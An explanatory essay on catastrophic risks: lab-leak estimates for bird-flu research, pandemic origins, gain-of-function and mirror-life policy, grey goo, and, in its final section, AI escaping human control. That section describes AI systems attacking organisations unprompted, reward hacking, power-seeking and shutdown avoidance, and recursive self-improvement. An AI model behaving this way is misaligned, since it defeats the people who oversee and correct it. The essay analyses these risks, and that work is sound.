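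Lipsitch and Inglesby answered each point in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). Fouchier had excluded bacterial infections but still counted the years worked by laboratories that studied bacteria. When no event occurs in *n* years, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 ÷ *n*, not 1 ÷ *n*. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years, that gives 0.15%, close to the original 0.2%. Many of the workers in the record would already have had vaccines and drugs, so reducing the rate for these precautions counted their benefit twice.

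They called both the factor of ten for extra safety and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Fouchier's precautions would also be useless if the virus left the building by mistake. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated.

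On the last two inputs, Fouchier argued that many mild cases of bird flu go unrecorded, which would make the disease look deadlier than it is. He also argued that none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence that many cases had been missed. Only six ferrets had caught the virus through the air, too few to rule out a death rate as high as 46%. They also pointed out that if a virus adapted to ferrets is harmless to people, the experiments reveal much less about the threat to people.

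Fouchier's figure, like the tiniest estimates for colliders, holds only if every assumption behind it is right. If there is a 1% chance that the precautions would not work as he expects, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applies in that case, the risk is about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his estimate. This does not make their highest figure likely, because that figure requires a virus that spreads among people as easily as pandemic influenza and still kills 60% of them, and nobody has shown that the altered viruses can do either.

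Fouchier also argued that nature is far more dangerous, since it has produced an influenza pandemic about every 30 years. That is a yearly chance of 3.3%. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the fourteen laboratories would add between 0.14% and 1.4% a year, so a natural pandemic would be between 2 and 24 times as likely. But the natural danger does not justify adding to it, as with colliders and asteroids.

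### Two pandemics of disputed origin

A laboratory accident may already have caused a pandemic. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. This type of influenza had disappeared twenty years earlier. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so the most natural explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer.

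That does not show how the virus got out. It may have infected a laboratory worker, or researchers may have given it to people in a vaccine trial. Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had few of today's protections, so the episode is weak evidence about the risk from a modern one. But if either explanation is right, scientists accidentally caused a pandemic. Estimates that count only infected laboratory workers also leave out the chance of a vaccine trial going wrong.

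The origin of COVID-19 is more bitterly disputed. Many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to a market in Wuhan, China, that sold live wild animals. Scientists later found genetic material from animals that can catch the virus in samples from stalls where the virus was present. This fits a natural origin, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related viruses from bats, which makes an accident there possible, but there is no public evidence that it had the virus before the outbreak.

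American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of covid-19. The National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, while the CIA said in January 2025 that it favoured a laboratory origin. Both had low confidence. A scientific advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not given the group the genetic sequences from early patients or the laboratory safety records it had requested.

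This is partly due to tension between governments. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China responded angrily and soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. American and Chinese officials have each suggested that the other country's laboratories were to blame. The Economist reports that the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American research partner, so investigators could not obtain records of work that the United States had helped to fund.

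Better relations might have produced those records, which could show whether the institute had a similar virus. But the question might have remained open, because officials closed the market on 1 January 2020 and most of the live animals were gone before anyone tested them. Even friendly governments have a motive to hide an accident that could make them responsible for millions of deaths. The dispute makes it harder to estimate the risk of future accidents, because nobody knows whether to count the worst pandemic in a century as a laboratory accident.

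### Catastrophe or extinction

Even in Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, about 23% of the world's population would die. That would exceed the threshold for what Bostrom calls the devastation of civilisation, but about three-quarters of humanity would survive. An escape would be an existential catastrophe only if the disease were much worse or the survivors could not rebuild.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give several reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. To do so, it would have to reach remote populations, infect people with rare genetic resistance and overcome every treatment. But diseases have wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. Diseases have also killed a very large share of some Native American peoples. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. A similar loss worldwide today would leave about 160 million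 people alive, probably enough to continue the species, though perhaps not to keep modern civilisation going.

To estimate the risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a 2015 report by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. It put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016–0.8% a year worldwide. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential:

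0.016% × 1/10,000 = 1.6 in 100 million, and 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 8 in 10 million.

Over a century, the risk is between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 12,500. Leaving out deliberate misuse halves it, so the accident risk is at most about 1 in 25,000. The weakest step is the assumed share of 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary", though they consider it very cautious. If the true share were one in a million, the risk would be a hundred times lower.

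Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is at least 400 times higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's. Much of the difference probably arises because Ord includes attacks with weapons that people might develop over the next hundred years, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie base their figure on present research. They say their figure leaves out the main source of future risk, which is that biotechnology may become much cheaper and easier to use. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*.

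Both numbers are very uncertain, as ÓhÉigeartaigh says of human-made risks in general. The lower estimate is the better guide for accidents alone, because an escaped virus would probably come from research that was not meant to produce something that could kill everyone. That could change if laboratories began making far more dangerous microbes. An accident could already kill millions, which is enough reason to regulate the work.

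### From Asilomar to a ban on funding

Biologists began by regulating themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations. The feared disasters did not happen, and NIH later relaxed many of the rules.

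Asilomar worked partly because few laboratories could do the research and most depended on a funder that could enforce the rules. The organisers also left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, but was secretly expanding its programme. In February 2025 about 300 people, including ethicists and security specialists, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed research on dangerous microbes, artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules. Their recommendations were not binding.

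In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the order into detailed rules. It bans federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society, for example by making a microbe more harmful or more contagious, or by bringing back an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals, and researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

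The policy partly deals with the problem that the mousepox experiment revealed. Researchers must predict dangerous results before they apply for funding, which the Canberra team could not have done. But if an experiment produces a dangerous result they did not predict, they must also stop at once and tell the government within 24 hours.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, who has long criticised the ferret studies, welcomed the policy, particularly its review of borderline cases. Other specialists told Infection Control Today that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The article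 also reports that 40 projects remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), paused projects stay on hold until the agency issues its own detailed rules. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

It does not ban privately funded research, since a ban would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must report such work each year, while the government only encourages others to follow similar rules.

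NIH also plans to replace the guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetically altered material to all research with microbes and toxins that could harm people. The draft would require laboratories at levels 3 and 4 to report every incident, according to a summary of the changes (NIH, 2026). If NIH also published how many laboratories work at each level, researchers could calculate the infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby had to approximate.

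International rules are much weaker. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, found no international regulations or guidelines for deciding whether such research should go ahead. WHO published guidance in 2022, but countries can ignore it. The United States has some influence abroad through its grants, and its new policy requires foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards. But the policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern", and NIH had already cut back its foreign grants. A laboratory that loses American funding has less reason to follow American rules. Even a grant does not guarantee cooperation, since the Wuhan institute received American money and refused to share its records.

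## Inventions that copy themselves: nanomachines and mirror bacteria

An escaped virus is dangerous mainly because it multiplies. Two inventions that nobody has yet made have caused alarm for the same reason. One is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself out of living things, a prospect called "grey goo". The other is a mirror bacterium, a cell made from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. The fear of grey goo faded after researchers worked out what such a machine would need and argued that nobody had a good reason to build one. Research on mirror bacteria increased the alarm about them, and several scientists who had hoped to create one now say that nobody should.

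### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that a machine takes a time *τ* to copy itself, and that every copy then does the same. After a time *t*, the total mass is

*M* = *m* × 2^(*t*/*τ*),

where *m* is the mass of the first machine. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a basic self-copying machine would contain at least 70 million atoms, weigh about 1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms and need about 100 seconds to make a copy. If nothing got in its way, the numbers would grow as follows.

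| Doublings | Time | Total mass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^−18 kg | One machine |
| 50 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2 grams | A small coin |
| 65 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 63 kg | An adult |
| 109 | 3 hours | 1.1 × 10^15 kg | All the carbon in living things |
| 142 | just under 4 hours | 9.5 × 10^24 kg | More than the Earth |

Freitas's own estimate for the fourth row is a little over two hours, because his formula assumes that each new part starts work before the machine is complete. The last row is hypothetical, since the machines would have run out of usable material long before. Most of the growth comes at the end. Ten doublings before the machines had used all the carbon in living things, they would have used only about a thousandth of it.

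The same formula gives absurd results for ordinary bacteria, the fastest of which divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every 20 minutes, its descendants would match the mass of carbon in the living world after about 100 doublings, or a day and a half. Bacteria have never done this in more than three billion years because they run out of food, compete with each other, and die from viruses, predators and their own waste. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a machine replicator would have limits too, since it would probably wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. The formula therefore gives a maximum speed, and the danger from a new replicator depends on which of the usual limits it would escape.

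### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the first well-known warning about self-copying nanomachines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected people to one day build "assemblers", tiny machines that make objects one molecule at a time. In a passage that Freitas quotes, Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This threat became known as "grey goo", though the machines need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to convey that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a weed.

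Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast this could happen. He first ruled out machines that consume rock, because its natural radioactivity supplies less than a hundred-billionth of the power they would need. The machines would instead consume living things, which supply both energy and carbon.

Nanomachines would also need time to spread. Carried by the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the planet from a single place, but six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. This would slow an accident far more than an attack, because an accident would normally start in one laboratory. A shortage of raw materials would slow both. The designs available to Freitas contained 4–8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% in the human body, and waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times longer.

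The tightest limit is heat. By the methods that Freitas could foresee, building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. Converting the whole living world, about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, would therefore release 5 × 10^23 joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, and by Freitas's formula an Earth 4°C warmer would lose an extra 10^16 joules or so every second. To keep the warming to 4°C, the machines would have to take at least

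5 × 10^23 ÷ 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

The machines could work faster only by making the planet hotter, and at 100°C they would boil the organisms they were eating. Even at that temperature, their last doubling would take about 12 days. Freitas concluded that people who watched for the heat could detect the machines early enough to stop them.

That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic. Drexler thought replicators might in theory produce a thousandth of the waste heat, which would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Early detection is also useful only if somebody can respond, and Freitas assumed that the defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the replicators. He also considered other disasters, such as machines that build themselves from the air and form a dust that blocks out sunlight. His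 better argument against an accident was that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be extremely hard to design and would take a long, deliberate effort, so nobody was likely to make one by mistake.

Bostrom reached a similar view in 2002, when he ranked, in rough order of probability, the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a grey goo accident sixth. Engineers could prevent an accident by avoiding self-copying, making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keeping them in sealed containers, or designing them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. These precautions would not stop someone who wanted to cause destruction, and Bostrom thought a destructive machine would be easier to develop than a defence against it.

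Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed the first precaution in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing never needs free-living replicators. A small factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly. The machines inside would be fixed in place and would rely on prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside, so a part that fell out could not feed itself. A free-living replicator would be a worse manufacturing tool, because it would have to carry its own equipment for finding food, digesting it and moving about. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might still build one on purpose, and they worried more about new weapons. That year Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

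This is stronger than a speed limit because it does not depend on how efficient the machines are. If nobody needs a free-living replicator to make anything useful, probably only people who want one for its own sake or as a weapon would build it.

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies, including self-copying nanomachines. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. Joy feared that a planetary defence made of such machines could itself attack living things.

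Nobody has had to settle that argument, because the machines do not exist. In a 2003 published debate with Drexler, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" could never control atoms well enough to build most things. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve. Chemists have since built molecular motors and simple arms that move or join molecules, but most commercial nanotechnology consists of fine particles, coatings and computer chips. Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything like an assembler that can copy itself in the wild. The fear of grey goo faded partly because of good arguments and partly because the technology stalled, and only the arguments would still apply if progress resumed.

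### Reversed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this chirality, and Louis Pasteur demonstrated it in 1848. Life mostly uses one form of each molecule. Proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" sugars. Biological molecules recognise each other by shape, so the reversed form of a molecule often fits badly. People can taste left-handed glucose but can't digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore. Somebody patented it as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make.

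If every molecule in a cell were reversed, however, the molecules should still fit each other as well as the originals do, because chemistry works almost identically for both forms. A mirror bacterium should therefore be able to grow and divide if it had food it could use. There is better reason to think this possible than there was for grey goo, because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves from whatever is around them and no machine has ever done so.

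For years, some biologists saw creating a mirror cell as an attractive long-term goal. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, was working towards one until she and others looked closely at the risks. In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in which she and 37 others warned scientists against creating a mirror cell. The group included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and published a 299-page technical report with the article. *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created". They were open to reconsidering if convincing evidence of safety emerged.

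### Could a mirror bacterium survive?

An escaped mirror bacterium would first have difficulty finding food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. But some simple nutrients have no handedness, and neither does carbon dioxide, which many bacteria use as their only source of carbon. It is unclear whether the mirror bacterium could find enough food to compete with ordinary bacteria, which can use these nutrients and many others.

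Mirror bacteria could spread even if they fed and grew slowly, as long as little killed them. Suppose that ordinary bacteria double every day, and that viruses and predators kill half of them every day, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that doubled only every ten days, but never died, would increase almost 100-billion-fold in a year if their food lasted. But losing just 7% of them a day, from any cause, would stop the growth. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument depends so heavily on natural enemies. Viruses that infect bacteria need their victim's molecular machinery to read their genes, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read them. Predators might swallow a mirror bacterium but struggle to digest it. Starvation, drying out and harsh chemicals would still kill some.

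### Would immunity fail?

Immune systems also recognise many of their targets by shape. Drug designers already use mirror-image molecules because enzymes can't easily break them down and the immune system largely ignores them. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, for example, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. If immune cells overlooked a whole mirror bacterium in the same way, it could multiply in the body without resistance. Animals and plants might be vulnerable too, because their molecules have the same handedness as ours.

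This evidence comes from individual molecules, and a growing cell might behave differently. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a bacterium to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors could try. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), an article on the Russian-language news site kz24, reports that British government advisers raised a related doubt. Reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid immune cells but also make it less able to infect the body's other cells, because infection often requires molecules that fit together.

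Both doubts are reasonable, but a bacterium does not need special adaptations to kill someone with no working immune defences. People with severe immune disorders can die from microbes that healthy people carry without harm. Most antibiotics have a handedness, so they would probably do little against mirror bacteria. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but The Straits Times notes that these would be much less effective without help from the patient's immune system. Drugs would also do little for wild animals and plants. However, skin and stomach acid should work equally well against mirror and ordinary bacteria, so exposure would not always lead to infection.

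### Could it spread everywhere?

In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse describe the technical report's most alarming claims, which are that mirror organisms could spread quickly around the world, fatally infect people, and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Nobody can confirm this without creating a mirror organism and taking that risk. Ordinary species have done great damage after arriving somewhere without their natural enemies. But many introduced species die out, and a mirror bacterium might too if it could use only a small part of the available food.

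For a catastrophe, an escaped mirror bacterium would have to feed itself, overcome immunity and spread widely. Someone who gave each of these a one in five chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the total at

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

These numbers are also invented, but they show that a person can doubt every step and still estimate a large risk. The result is 800 times the most pessimistic limit for a strangelet disaster at RHIC based on Jaffe and colleagues' evidence.

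A worldwide outbreak of mirror bacteria would not necessarily kill everyone, but some of the usual reasons for doubting that a disease could cause extinction would be weaker. Rare genetic resistance might not help, since nobody has an immune system built from reversed molecules. Isolation would protect remote communities less from a bacterium that lives in soil and water than from an infection that passes between people. A mirror bacterium could also threaten crops and livestock. These differences make an existential catastrophe easier to imagine than with an altered influenza virus, but no one has a sound way to estimate its probability.

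### How far off it is

Nobody can yet make a mirror cell. Two signatories of the warning wrote in Think Global Health that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who also signed, said it was "probably quite some ways" off. *The story of mirror life* reports estimates of up to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

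Advances in synthetic cells and AI could shorten these times. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell shows that biologists are getting better at making a cell's parts work together, although it was not a mirror cell and The Straits Times does not count it as alive. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a sufficiently powerful AI system could bring mirror bacteria much closer.

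### Meetings and funding bans

Some researchers thought the warning came too early. *Mirror Life*, a January 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, reported their view that calling for a moratorium was unwise before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. The discussion continued at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, where more than 150 experts met. *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, from Particle.news, reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist and another signatory, then called for laws against creating mirror organisms.

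The argument for acting early is that governments might not get a second chance. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) described a rare opportunity to stop a global threat from emerging, instead of trying to control it afterwards. RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy in July 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, it warned that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible, and that there might be few warning signs beforehand. RAND rejected secrecy because the materials and skills are available in many countries, and recommended that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers.

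Official bodies have mostly sided with the signatories. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board called the risks of self-copying mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, but their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion and does not present agreed conclusions.

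The firmest decision so far is in a footnote to the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, issued in July 2026. The footnote, in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson called the addition "excellent". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will also consider rules for privately funded work, which the ban does not cover. No government had passed a law against making mirror organisms by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Later that month, scientists and officials met in Singapore to discuss what such rules should contain.

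They still disagree about where to draw the line. A ban on making a complete, self-copying mirror cell would do little harm, because hardly anyone has suggested a practical use for one. Banning the earlier steps could do more harm, because research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells may lead to new medicines. More than 20 approved drugs already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The Straits Times suggests that scrutiny should increase as research combines abilities that bring a mirror organism closer. This is more sensible than a ban on the whole field, though reviewers would have to notice when several harmless projects added up to a dangerous one. The objection that a moratorium is premature is much stronger against a broad ban than a narrow one.

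### Two ways of giving something up

People can have most of the benefits of nanomachines and mirror-image biology without building a free-living replicator. Phoenix and Drexler's factories would make products without one, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a mirror cell. Restraint therefore means giving up unusually little. Giving up something like bird flu research is much harder, because its supporters say the benefit comes from the dangerous experiment itself.

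The two analyses reached different conclusions because their findings about natural limits differed. Freitas identified several limits that would slow a nanomachine, and nobody knew how to build one. The researchers who studied mirror bacteria found that some of the most important limits on ordinary bacteria might not apply. The analysts also had different interests. Freitas and Drexler wanted nanotechnology to go ahead, so their reassurance deserved checking by people who didn't want that. Adamala and some of her colleagues argued against one of their own goals, which makes their warning more credible, though it doesn't answer Perrin's questions about immunity.

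They also chose to explain the danger publicly, at least a decade before anyone could make mirror bacteria. Like Szilard in Bostrom's story of an atomic bomb that is easy to make, they could not warn their colleagues without alerting other people too. RAND warns that some people might pursue mirror life because they doubt the danger, believe they could control it, or want a weapon. But without a public warning, well-meaning biologists might have kept working towards a mirror cell, and public funders would have had no reason to refuse them.

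Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, so choosing not to is relatively easy. The choice will be harder if synthetic cells become routine and a laboratory is only a few steps from making a mirror cell, particularly if it believes that a rival will make one first.

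## Artificial intelligence that escapes human control

Biologists who once hoped to make a mirror cell now say that nobody should, but the leading AI companies are competing to build systems more capable than any person. Many researchers fear that such a system would pursue something its makers did not intend, and that people could not stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misalignment, as distinct from misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm.

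In July 2026, AI systems under test attacked real organisations without being instructed to. These incidents are good evidence for some parts of the argument that AI could escape human control, but much weaker evidence that the result would be extinction.

### The argument step by step

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that the builders of the first superintelligence might make a mistake and "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind", and that its intelligence might give it the power to succeed. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. He ranked this kind of mistake fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, just above an engineered germ.

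A fuller version has five steps, any of which could fail.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A system becomes far more capable than people at most tasks | Progress stalls, or remains limited to fields such as software |
| Its goals differ from what its makers meant | Training reliably produces the intended goals, or tests reveal the mistake |
| Its goals give it reason to keep running and gain resources | It has only brief, limited tasks, or its training makes it accept being switched off |
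| People cannot stop it | People notice in time and still control the computers and electricity it needs |
| The outcome is permanent | Survivors regain control or rebuild |

The second step is plausible because developers train a modern system by rewarding results that score well, rather than programming its goals directly. The system may learn to get a high score in a way they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

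The third step does not require the system to hate people or be conscious. A system designed to cure a disease cannot finish if someone switches it off, and it could probably work faster with more money and computers. The same is true of many other goals. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that not every capable AI system must seek power, because this depends on the system and the limits on what it can do.

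The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a 65% chance that building the relevant kind of system would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build it. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones at 40%, and the chance that some systems would then seek power in very harmful ways at 65%. Finally, he gave a 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose power as a result, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the total is

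0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The calculation mainly helps people see where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can change the 40% to 4%, which lowers the total to 0.5%. The calculation covers only one route to disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using a single formula for all of them.

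### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the first step by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is a doubling about every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks were too short to measure such systems reliably.

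This is rapid progress, but a system that fails half the time is far from able to overpower its makers. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, unlike much of what a system would need to do to escape control, such as winning people's trust or running a factory.

### When AI improves AI

Progress could become much faster if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, a prospect called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that a system able to build its own successor might increase the risk of people losing control. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some mean any contribution by AI to better AI, while others mean only research that no longer needs people, or feedback strong enough to make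 growth faster than exponential.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same level of capability with half the computing. They define the strength of the feedback as

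*s* = *a* + *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is usually well below 1, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. The other term is AI's own contribution. A 1% rise in efficiency makes the system *c*% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up new improvements by *b*%.

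Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last if *s* is below 1, and less time if *s* is above 1. The table is based on the assumptions that *s* stays constant and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Strength of feedback, *s* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
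| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 months |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. Nothing real can grow to infinity, so *s* would eventually have to fall, but a few years with *s* above 1 could be enough to change the world.

A shortage of data or of computers for experiments could lower *s*, as could AI speeding up only part of the work. If half of the computing goes into a process that AI cannot improve, even eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. But progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if there are enough workers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about research in general, and AI companies can add workers by running more copies of a system.

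Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether *s* has already passed 1. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey of Anthropic staff, they reported being about four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is

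4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, they would have had to be more than nine times as productive. Even four times is probably an overestimate, because people judged their own work, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency is rising tenfold a year. If so, and if effort grew as they assumed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They call the calculation very rough, and it is better evidence that the feedback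 may be near the threshold than that it is safely below it.

Direct tests of AI research have also produced mixed results. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026). Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and the AI models started from a late version. Each could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches.

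Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. When its researchers and Claude Mythos Preview faced the same decisions about AI research, the model did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Researchers are also using AI more. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This spending suggests that the company finds the agents useful, but it does not prove that they produce better research.

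In the note on METR's website, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even without one, people could lose control of AI if tests and safeguards improved more slowly than the systems did. A rapid acceleration would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time to find and correct mistakes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

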